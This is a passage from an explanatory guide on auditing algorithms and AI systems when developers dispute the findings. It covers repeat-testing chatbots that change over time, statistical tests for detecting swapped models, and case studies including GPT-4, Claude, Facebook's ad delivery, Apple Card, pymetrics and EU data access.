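Epic's experience is a reason not to dismiss a developer's figures automatically. But an unpublished figure should not override a finding that others can check, at least until the developer has answered some questions about that figure.

- **What was the method?** The developer should say what it counted as a failure, when it measured the outcome and which variables it held constant. The answers explain much of the difference between Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 and Michigan's 0.63. If the developer says that the auditor missed a variable, it should report the gap both with and without that variable.
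- **What is the denominator?** A rate needs the number of cases behind it and a description of who was left out, and a claim of "no significant difference" needs a margin of error.
- **What period and version does it cover?** Epic's original data came from 2013 to 2015, while the hospitalisations in the Michigan study were from 2018 and 2019. A figure from before an update, or from a different group of customers, may be correct and still say little about the system the auditor tested.
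- **Who checked it?** A review by the developer's own staff is better than none. An outside reviewer adds much more if they chose the tests, saw the underlying records and were free to publish a bad result. It also helps to ask whether the developer planned the analysis before it saw the audit, because one that it ran afterwards may be the most favourable of several.
- **Why can't the developer show it?** Privacy is a good reason to withhold individual medical or financial records, but not to withhold totals for large groups, which Zaccour and colleagues found could be both private and accurate. Trade secrecy may justify hiding a formula, but it hardly explains hiding the number of people in a test. A developer that won't release even the counts can still let an independent reviewer see them in confidence. If it refuses that too, the figure deserves very little weight unless an authority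 compels disclosure.

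## Repeat the test on a system that changes

Some developers accept an audit's result but say it is out of date because they have since changed the system. Others try the auditor's prompts, get good answers and conclude that the audit was wrong. If a repeat audit doesn't find the problem, either the first result was wrong or the system has changed, and the new answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

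### Why the same prompt gets a different answer

The simplest reason a repeated test can give a different result is chance. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then normally picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely word and so give the same output each time, but in practice it often doesn't. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that providers process many users' requests in batches, and that the other requests in a batch slightly alter the calculation. Differences in hardware and software also alter it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to commercial copies of two open models with random sampling turned off. The outputs never exactly matched those from the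 researchers' own copies.

Companies also change models without announcing it. For more than four months, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies offer particular models. They found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details.

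A model can change while its name stays the same. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints over 23 days. One change occurred because the company running the endpoint had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different model, according to its public change log.

When a company withdraws an old version, outsiders can no longer repeat the test on it. A chatbot may tailor its answers to a user's saved information, so two people can get different results on the same day. And a developer that received the auditor's questions before publication may have fixed only the answers to those questions.

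### How to tell a wrong result from a changed system

In March, nurses graded 30% of the invented health chatbot's 1,000 answers as unsafe. Suppose the auditor repeats the test in June, sending the same 40 scenarios 25 times each, and the unsafe share is 12%. Because the scenarios are the same, the only random error comes from variation in the chatbot's answers to each scenario, and the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points. Chance doesn't explain a fall of 18 points, but a change in the chatbot, the grading or the test setup could.

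The saved answers from March can settle the question about grading. The auditor mixes them with the June answers, removes the dates and gives them all to new graders. If the graders mark about 30% of the March answers as unsafe, the first result was right and the chatbot has since improved. If they mark only 12% of them as unsafe, the original nurses were stricter, and the chatbot may not have changed.

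To check whether the test itself has changed, the auditor can run the whole test in both months on an open model, downloaded to a computer where nobody can update it. If that model's failure rate also drops sharply, something in the test has changed. If its rate stays stable, it is much more likely that the developer changed the chatbot.

Keeping the prompts fixed also matters because the triage replications showed that a new wording or answer format can change the score by itself. Running the test on several days before publication shows how much the results vary when nothing important has happened. The version name is worth recording, although a new name is stronger evidence that the system has changed than an unchanged name is that it hasn't.

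If an auditor can still get the old version, the best method is to test both versions on the same day. Critics did this in a 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had become worse.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By July 2023 many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, and a new study seemed to confirm it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released in March and June. One task was to say whether a number was prime. The March version correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

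Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They ran both versions on 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime) and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" while the June version nearly always answered "composite". The model's default answer had changed, but neither version was checking for divisors. The March version would list the possible divisors and then reject them all without doing the divisions.

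Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study had found changes in behaviour but no evidence of lost ability. They made a similar objection to its programming test, in which the June version lost marks for adding text around its code.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite. (The paper prints 99.7%, but the two shares it adds total 98.7%.) The average answer shrank from 638 characters to four because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step. That instruction had raised the March version's accuracy by 24 points but made almost no difference in June.

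The two teams' results for the March version look contradictory because they used different composite numbers. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even and about 95% have a divisor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with divisors that small. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, its 84% overall accuracy means it recognised about 70% of the random composites. It could apparently spot easy composites when it wrote out its steps, but it guessed on hard ones.

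The revised study therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 answered this prompt less accurately in June, but not that it had become worse at mathematics, since a different prompt might have brought the step-by-step reasoning back. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this is little comfort to someone whose usual prompt has stopped working. OpenAI conceded that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", in a July 2023 statement quoted in an article that the Genetic Literacy Project republished.

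The critics could check the claim quickly because the researchers had released their data and OpenAI still offered both versions. But OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months, so a year later the critics might have had only the saved answers to work from.

### The complaints about Claude

In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers. Most of the evidence was anecdotal, and Anthropic later said it had at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. In early September the company announced that bugs had affected "a small percentage" of requests to its Sonnet 4 model for almost a month, as the software developer Willison (2025) noted.

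The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the full explanation followed on 17 September. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults:

- From 5 August, some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
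- Also from 25 August, a change to the way Claude picked words triggered a hidden bug in other software. Anthropic confirmed this for its Haiku 3.5 model but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

"A small percentage" accurately described the share of requests affected but was misleading about the share of users. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even if 0.8% of requests had gone wrong at random, somebody who sent 45 would have had a 30% chance of at least one bad answer. The faults were clustered, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and both groups described their experience correctly.

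A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is also easy to miss in testing, since a hundred independent requests would not trigger it about 45% of the time. Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read.

Users complained again in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code, and some had much better records. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group, analysed 6,852 session files and more than 234,000 tool calls (steps in which the model runs a command or opens a file), according to the news report *Mystery solved* (2026). Customers who keep such logs can compare the tool's behaviour before and after any date. But their work may also have become harder over the same period, and logs from a single tool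 include no comparison model to rule that out.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, confirmed three causes:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Where it had an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sessions that used the default |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
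| Hidden instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Claude Code generally, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

None of these changes affected the API. An auditor who repeated users' tasks through the API in early April would have found nothing wrong and might have dismissed the complaints. An auditor who used Claude Code but started a new session for each test, which is normally good practice, would have missed the second fault. Anthropic's staff had similar trouble because many of them used a different version from the public, and an unrelated change hid the bug in most of their sessions.

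Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, and Willison (2026) agreed that the models were not to blame. But Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default effort to make the tool faster, after its own tests found slightly lower intelligence at that setting. It told users in a message inside the product. The tool had therefore become worse, as users complained, although the underlying model had not, as Anthropic said.

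Both explanations come from the company, and outsiders can't verify the percentages or rule out other causes. The admissions are fairly credible because they are specific and embarrassing. Anthropic's statement that it never reduces quality because of high demand is harder to check from outside.

### AlgorithmWatch's before-and-after test

Unlike the Claude users, who discovered a change after it had happened, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch planned for one in 2024. The German states of Thuringia and Saxony held elections on 1 September that year, and Brandenburg held one on 22 September. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* explains that the group reported errors about the first two elections to the companies, then used the third to see whether the answers changed. The group wrote 817 prompts and collected 598,717 answers between 29 July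 and 30 September.

| System | Before the first two elections | Before the Brandenburg election |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot, chatbot | Blocked about 35% of questions | Blocked about 80% |
| Google Gemini, API | 45% of answers inaccurate | 60% inaccurate |
| GPT-3.5, API | About 30% inaccurate | About 30% inaccurate |
| GPT-4o, API | About 14% inaccurate | About 14% inaccurate |

Only Microsoft seems to have acted on the report. Its safeguard blocked most questions to Copilot about how to vote, but sometimes only 2% of those about parties or candidates. About 5% to 10% of the answers Copilot did give contained clear errors. If that share did not change as blocking increased, the increase cut the number of wrong answers per 100 questions from between three and seven to one or two.

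The group had dated answers from both August and October, so someone who found no problems with Copilot in October could not use that to dismiss the August result. The second round was about a different election, so Microsoft could not have passed it just by correcting the answers that AlgorithmWatch had reported.

The new election also made some results harder to interpret. Gemini's higher error rate could be due to a change in the model or to harder questions about Brandenburg. The steady results for the two GPT models suggest that the questions were not harder in general, but they may still have been harder for Gemini. The timing doesn't prove that the report caused Microsoft's change, since the company might have strengthened its safeguards before an election anyway. AlgorithmWatch's account is plausible, though, because Microsoft worked with the group and gave it some usage data.

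The Gemini and GPT figures come from APIs because technical limits prevented automated collection from those chatbots. The Gemini chatbot itself blocked election questions very effectively, as it had in Proof News' retest earlier that year, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of what ordinary users saw.

### A test for whether the model has changed

An auditor can also use statistics to check whether two sets of answers came from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. It works like this:

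1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect around ten answers to each from a trusted source, such as a downloaded copy of the model. Answers saved from the same API at an earlier date also work.
2. Collect the same number from the system in question, with the same settings.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Calculate the average similarity within the first set, within the second set, and between the two sets.
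5. Add the two "within" averages and subtract twice the "between" average.
6. Shuffle all the answers to each prompt into two random piles and repeat the calculation, about 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, conclude that the two sources differ.

For example, suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average. If answers from different sets also match at 12, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and there is no sign of a change. If they match at only 8, the result is 12 + 12 − 16 = 8. The shuffles show whether that is more than chance would produce.

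With the threshold in step 6, the test wrongly reports a difference in 5% of cases where there is none. In simulations, Gao and colleagues found that it typically detected 77% of cases in which someone had compressed the model to save money or added a hidden watermark to its text. It almost always detected a completely different model.

The team then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. The team used a stricter 1% false alarm rate here, so chance would account for less than one of them. One author co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and the team released its code and data so others can check the result.

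Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when a provider sent only 20% of requests to a compressed model. They also warn that running the same model on different software can cause a false alarm.

Newer tests are cheaper or more sensitive, though some need more access. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs a local copy of the genuine model, so it doesn't work on closed models such as GPT and Claude. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues instead use the probabilities that some APIs return with each word. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace supplied these probabilities.

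The method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words, because even a tiny change to the model tends to make one of them clearly more likely. Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The method reached an AUC of 0.90 at telling changed models from unchanged ones, compared with 0.61 for a version of Gao and colleagues' test on the same budget.

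*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks which model is being served by asking it to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The auditor first needs 1,000 answers to each question from a trusted source. Five questions, sent 50 times each, then gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time for the four models examined most closely, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. But for one of the models, adding an instruction such as "answer in lowercase" produced a positive result almost every time, although the model was the same. A positive result therefore shows that something has changed, but doesn't identify the change.

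If the test finds a clear difference between the old and new answers, a failed repeat can't refute the original audit. If it finds none, and the repeat still produces far fewer failures, the most likely explanation is a problem with the original grading or setup. The choice of prompts matters because questions about favourite colours, for example, would never have revealed Copilot's new election filter. Gao and colleagues' test works with any prompts, so an auditor can run it on the audit's own questions and use the saved answers as the reference.

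### What an audit should publish

Chen and colleagues released their prompts and the models' answers, and ProPublica's release of its COMPAS data let an outsider find a serious error three years later. An audit of a system that may change should publish:

- every prompt word for word, including follow-up messages
- the product, version name, settings and type of account, and whether the auditor used the API or the chatbot
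- every answer in full, with its date and time, including refusals and error messages
- the grading rules and the grade for each answer
- the number of repeats, and any answers the auditor left out, with the reason
- the results for a comparison model
- the date the auditor warned the developer, and what the warning contained
- the code for collecting and analysing the answers.

The auditor should keep volunteers' names, account details, private conversations and any combination of details that would identify someone out of the public files. If a prompt reliably gets a model to give dangerous instructions, the auditor can publish a description and the failure rate, and show the full text to the developer and an independent reviewer. On the day of the audit, the auditor can also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld files, which is a short code calculated from their contents. Even a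 one-letter edit would produce a different code, so the auditor can later use the hash to prove that nobody has altered the files.

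## Bring in someone who can see inside

Even a careful repeat of the test won't settle a dispute if the deciding evidence is in the developer's records. Someone has to examine those records. A regulator can investigate, a court can order disclosure, a law can give researchers access, or the developer can agree to an audit.

| Route | Who chooses the question | What they can see | What they may publish | How long it has taken |
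|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The regulator, within the laws it enforces | Records it demands from the company | Its conclusions, but rarely the records | 16 months for Apple Card, over three years for Facebook's housing ads |
| Court | The two sides, within their legal claims | Documents and testimony that a judge orders either side to provide | Rulings are public, but a judge can keep company records secret | X's suit against Media Matters was unresolved after 29 months |
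| Researchers with legal access | The researchers, if the question fits the law | The data an authority approves | Results must be free to read, but the data usually stays private | No approvals in the EU scheme's first ten months |
| Agreed audit | The developer and the auditor, by contract | What the developer provides | What the contract allows | A year from contract to published paper for pymetrics |

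### Facebook's housing and job advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, and Facebook's software selects which of those people see it. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested that selection in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019) by buying ads, aiming them at identical audiences and comparing who saw them.

Facebook told advertisers the sex and location of the people an advertisement reached, but not their race. The team therefore used public voter records from North Carolina, which list race, to build audiences in which the Black voters lived in one set of regions and the white voters in another. It could then use Facebook's location figures to estimate how many people of each race had seen an advertisement.

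In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black. Housing ads also reached audiences that differed by race, although the team had aimed them at the same people.

Facebook could have blamed its users, since men may click more often on pictures of lumberjacks. To test this, the team made some pictures almost transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Pictures associated with men still went mostly to men. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's own software must have produced the difference. A black-box test can therefore sometimes locate a cause inside a system, if the auditor finds an input that only one part of the system can read.

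Facebook did not dispute the numbers. It said it was examining its delivery system and pointed to changes it had announced in March 2019, which stopped advertisers from using age, sex or postcode to target housing, job and credit ads. But the team's ads had identical target audiences, so these changes could not have removed the skew it found.

The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination a few days before the study appeared, so the audit didn't start the government's case, but it gave the public independent evidence for one of the main allegations. The case reached federal court in June 2022. According to NAR Focus' *Meta Implements New Housing Ads Platform After DOJ Fair Housing Settlement* (2023), the government objected to Facebook's targeting tools and also to its delivery algorithms, which neither advertisers nor users could inspect.

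Facebook's owner, Meta, settled the same day. It denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $115,054, the most the law allowed, according to Reuters (2022). That was about half a minute's revenue for the company, so the remedy mattered more than the payment. The Department of Justice required Meta to stop using its Special Ad Audience tool for housing advertisements and to build a new delivery system by December 2022. If the government found the new system inadequate, the settlement would end, The Washington Times (2022) reported, and the lawsuit could resume.

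Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people eligible to see a housing advertisement with those who see it. If women make up half of the eligible audience but only 30% of the people who see the advertisement, the system should show it to more women. It does the same for estimated race and ethnicity. Meta therefore had to measure the gap that outside auditors could infer only from voter records and locations.

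In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets, which the Department of Justice said Meta would have to meet in stages. By the end of that year, the gap had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of covered housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. An independent reviewer was to check the results. Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight* reports that this was the first time a court had overseen Meta's ad delivery, and that the oversight would last until June 2026.

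The case settled without a judge ruling on whether the audit was right. The settlement covered only housing because the government had sued under the Fair Housing Act, although the audit's most striking results were about jobs. Meta planned to extend the system to job and credit advertisements during 2023. A regulator that receives an auditor's finding is likely to act only on the part its laws cover.

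### The Apple Card investigation

In the Apple Card case, a regulator looked inside the lending process and did not find the discrimination against women that critics expected. Apple launched the credit card in 2019 with the bank Goldman Sachs, which decided who got one and set the credit limits. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said his limit was ten times his wife's. Other customers made similar complaints, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation.

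Couples like these are a weak test of sex discrimination. Two people can share a house and a bank account but have very different credit histories, for instance if one took out the loans and the other only used a card in their partner's name. Like The Markup's mortgage analysis, the complaints didn't account for credit history, and they came from people who had chosen to speak up. They were still a good reason to investigate, because customers couldn't see how the bank had calculated their credit limits.

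The department examined the bank's policies, internal records and data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, deliberate or otherwise. Women and men with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar terms. The department criticised the bank's customer service and its poor explanations of its decisions, which had made the suspicion worse.

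This is much better evidence than the tweets or a statement from Goldman Sachs would have been, since the department could demand the records and had no product to defend. But it did not publish the applicants' data, so outsiders could not check its analysis as Barenstein checked ProPublica's. Its conclusion was also about the law, which lets lenders use credit histories that reflect older inequalities between men and women. The department acknowledged that unequal access to credit remained a problem.

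Without outsiders, regulators don't always know where to look. Raji and colleagues point out that before the Gender Shades audit, NIST's regular tests of face recognition had not measured differences between demographic groups. They also warn that agencies often lack the staff to audit algorithms. A complaint is more likely to get attention if it names the product, the dates, the affected group and the records that would settle the dispute.

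### What a court can order

Someone harmed by a system can also sue and ask the judge to order the company to produce documents. This is often the only way to learn what the developer knew. But a court decides only what the legal claim requires, and the company can settle before anyone sees the evidence. In the Loomis case, a criminal defendant took his objection to COMPAS to Wisconsin's supreme court, and the formula stayed secret.

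A judge can also order the auditor to hand over records, as happened to Media Matters, discussed below. An auditor should therefore assume from the start that the developer's lawyers may read the team's emails and drafts.

### The audit that pymetrics agreed to

An audit that the company agrees to can avoid much of this delay and conflict. Its value depends on the contract, and the pymetrics audit is a useful example because the auditors published their contract.

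The company has job applicants play twelve short games, then recommends those who play like an employer's best workers. It said each of its models met the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for detecting unfair hiring. Under this rule, the lowest group's pass rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. If 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women must pass.

As Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the audit was meant to check whether the company's software really enforced this rule. The contract, signed in March 2020, contained several safeguards for the auditors' independence:

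- pymetrics paid Northeastern University in full before the auditors delivered their findings.
- The company could comment on drafts, but the auditors had the final say.
- If they found a fault, they would give the company 30 days to fix it before they discussed it in public.
- Only source code, data and internal manuals were confidential.

The company had protection too. According to *Algorithm Audits*, before Wilson could see the code, he had to promise not to take a job with a competitor.

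The auditors read the code from seven completed projects and confirmed that it applied the rule correctly. They then acted as a dishonest employer and fed the software manipulated training data, but could not get a biased model past its checks. However, they found that nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics employee from skipping the checks and releasing a model. The company relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer to prevent this. The auditors thought this was reasonable and concluded that pymetrics had passed.

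### Who set the scope

The main criticism of the pymetrics audit is that the company had too much influence over what it would test. Before it began, the auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups. They also agreed not to examine combinations of race and sex. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Pass rate, both sexes |
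|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 55% |
| Black applicants | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 45% |
| Pass rate, both races | 55% | 45% | |

Women pass at 82% of the men's rate, and Black applicants at 82% of the white rate, so the model meets the rule for both sex and race. But Black women pass at only 67% of the rate for white men, and the agreed audit would not have detected that gap.

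The company explained that US regulators did not require tests of such combinations, and that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard the regulators had not set could expose it to legal disputes. These reasons explain the decision, but they don't make the audit more informative about Black women.

The audit also did not test whether the games identify good workers, as Wilson stressed in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). A test that picked people by coin toss would satisfy the four-fifths rule. The company confidentially presented its own research on the games to the auditors, who urged it to publish the results.

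This audit had two other limits, which most agreed audits share. The auditors had to assume that the code they received was the code in use, although they watched a staff member build and release a model. Four of the paper's eight authors also worked for pymetrics. According to the paper, these four did not alter the audit's methods or results, and the published contract and the auditors' own final report make that easier to believe.

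The audit is therefore good evidence that the standard software enforced the four-fifths rule in the summer of 2020, but a company that cited it as proof of fair hiring would be overstating its findings. Critics accused another hiring company, HireVue, of overstating the findings of an audit by Cathy O'Neil's firm. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), HireVue announced that its software worked "as advertised", but the audit had covered only a test for applicants at the start of their careers.

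Companies can read too much into the results of an outsider's method in the same way. Raji and colleagues mention that the face recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy for every demographic group under the ACLU's test method. Even if true, this claim did not address the legal objections to how Clearview had collected its photographs.

A harsh audit may also change little if nobody can enforce it. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned an audit of its civil rights record. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* reports that the audit, published in July 2020, called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Facebook promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all, and the auditors could not force it to adopt the rest. The housing settlement, by contrast, set deadlines and targets, and a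 judge oversaw it.

Before relying on an agreed audit in a dispute, it is worth asking for the contract and checking that the audit tested the disputed claim. It is better still if the outside auditor who made the original finding helps write the audit question. If the developer refuses to include the disputed product or group, the dispute remains unresolved.

### Legal access under the EU's Digital Services Act

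European law gives researchers a way to get data without the company's consent. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", such as illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

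In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list, classing it as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI systems. Companies then have four months to comply, so researchers should soon be able to ask for OpenAI's data as well. The Act doesn't help with products like COMPAS or Epic's sepsis model, which aren't online platforms.

Article 40 has separate rules for two kinds of data. Since 2023, researchers have been able to ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts, in a form that a computer can collect. Since October 2025, they can also apply for data that only the company can see. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for the second kind:

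1. The researchers apply through an online portal. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish the results free of charge. They also have to explain why they need the data and how they will protect it.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base has 80 working days to approve the application or give reasons for refusing.
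3. If it approves, it orders the company to provide the data by a certain date and sets the conditions. It may require researchers to work in a secure environment that they can't copy data from.
4. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Commercial interests alone are not a reason to refuse.
5. If the company loses that argument, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator doesn't have to take part.

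Mediation can add up to 65 working days, so a contested request may take nearly seven months, not counting the time for the company's first objection. The regulator can also extend its own deadline.

The data could settle several objections that outsiders have trouble answering. The regulation lists records of what individual users saw, which would show how common a problem is in real use. It also lists the results of a company's own experiments with new features. Logs of changes to the company's moderation systems are on the list too, and they could show whether a system had changed since an audit. The company must supply documentation explaining the data, and it can't restrict which analytical software the researchers use.

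### How the first requests have fared

Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the Commission was already investigating. Ireland's regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, close to the 80-day limit. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the experience.

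The application failed on five of seven criteria. Among other things, the researchers had not justified the amount of data or the period it covered, and had not shown that they would keep the data secure. They also could not prove that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and assumed that Dutch rules applied, but that regulator's opinion was not binding.

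They accept much of the blame and advise others to treat an application as a legal case, with help from their university's lawyers, data protection staff and security staff. The advice is sensible for a university, but few small newsrooms or campaign groups could follow it, even if they qualified as research organisations.

Other applicants have not done much better. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). In September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarised a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who said that regulators had still not approved any. She also said that platforms must list their data in catalogues, but that these were superficial so far, so applicants have to guess what data exists.

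This route is therefore too slow for a dispute about a chatbot that may change next month. It better suits long-running problems, such as how a platform recommends content to teenagers. Even then, an approved researcher may not be allowed to share the data, so nobody else could repeat the analysis. Goanta and Iamnitchi raise this as a problem for peer review.

Access to public data has a longer record, and the Commission has begun to enforce it. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, report that X was accepting 4.7% of applications in May 2024 and had three part-time employees to assess them. X rejected people for living outside the EU, though the law lets them apply, and steered them towards a paid service that cost at least $5,000 a month.

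A high approval rate doesn't guarantee good data either. Bruns noted from another talk that TikTok approved about three quarters of applications, while X rejected about three quarters. Yet in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had both failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta replied that it complies with the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

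### Facebook's action against two research projects

While outsiders wait for official access, they depend on methods such as scraping and donated data, which companies can try to block. New York University's Ad Observatory studied political ads on Facebook using a browser extension that volunteers installed. The extension copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts, which also cut off their access to its official ad data.

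Facebook said the extension broke its ban on scraping and collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. It also suggested that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to act.

Facebook had a serious reason to worry about privacy after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a researcher's quiz app harvested data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app. But the facts did not support its argument in this case. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it collected advertisements, not people's private posts or friends. The people who had not consented were advertisers, whose advertisements Facebook had already shown to the public. The FTC then wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research, and the company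 conceded the point.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch ran a similar project, in which about 1,500 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded what Instagram put in their feeds. In 2020 the group reported that Instagram appeared to favour pictures of people showing bare skin. Facebook, which owns Instagram, disputed the method. In May 2021 it told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms of service and might also break EU privacy law, because the feeds contained other people's posts. AlgorithmWatch ended the project before Facebook took formal action.

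AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, closed the project in July and deleted the data it had collected. Facebook denied that it had threatened legal action. The privacy objection was somewhat stronger here, since a feed contains posts by people who never joined the study. AlgorithmWatch said it had deleted those posts as soon as they arrived. An independent reviewer could have checked this while the project continued, but AlgorithmWatch felt unable to fight a company with Facebook's resources.

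### X's lawsuits against its critics

In July 2023 X went further and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had accused the platform in published reports of failing to remove hateful posts. X claimed that the group had broken its contract by scraping posts, and that the reports had cost X millions of dollars in advertising.

A federal judge in California dismissed the case on 25 March 2024, as the Knight Institute's *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)* (2024) records. The judge wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" and found that X had not properly shown any loss from the scraping itself. X said it would appeal. Because X had not sued for defamation, the judge did not have to decide whether the reports were accurate.

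In its other suit, X does attack the method of a test. In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, published screenshots of major brands' ads next to pro-Nazi posts. X sued in Texas, alleging that Media Matters had engineered these results by using an account that followed only extremists and big brands and by refreshing the page repeatedly. X said its own records showed that only Media Matters had seen the ads from IBM, Comcast and Oracle beside those posts.

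If X's records are right, they would refute a claim that users often saw such pairings, but not the claim that X's system could produce them. X accepts in its own complaint that the advertisements appeared there. Outsiders can't check X's count, so in principle a court is a good place to settle the matter.

In practice, much of the argument so far has been about where X can sue Media Matters. In July 2025 an appeals court told the Texas judge to reconsider whether the case belonged in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters' Texas to California Bid* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that in December another appeals court overturned an order that had stopped X from suing Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. It adds that Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars on the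 fight.

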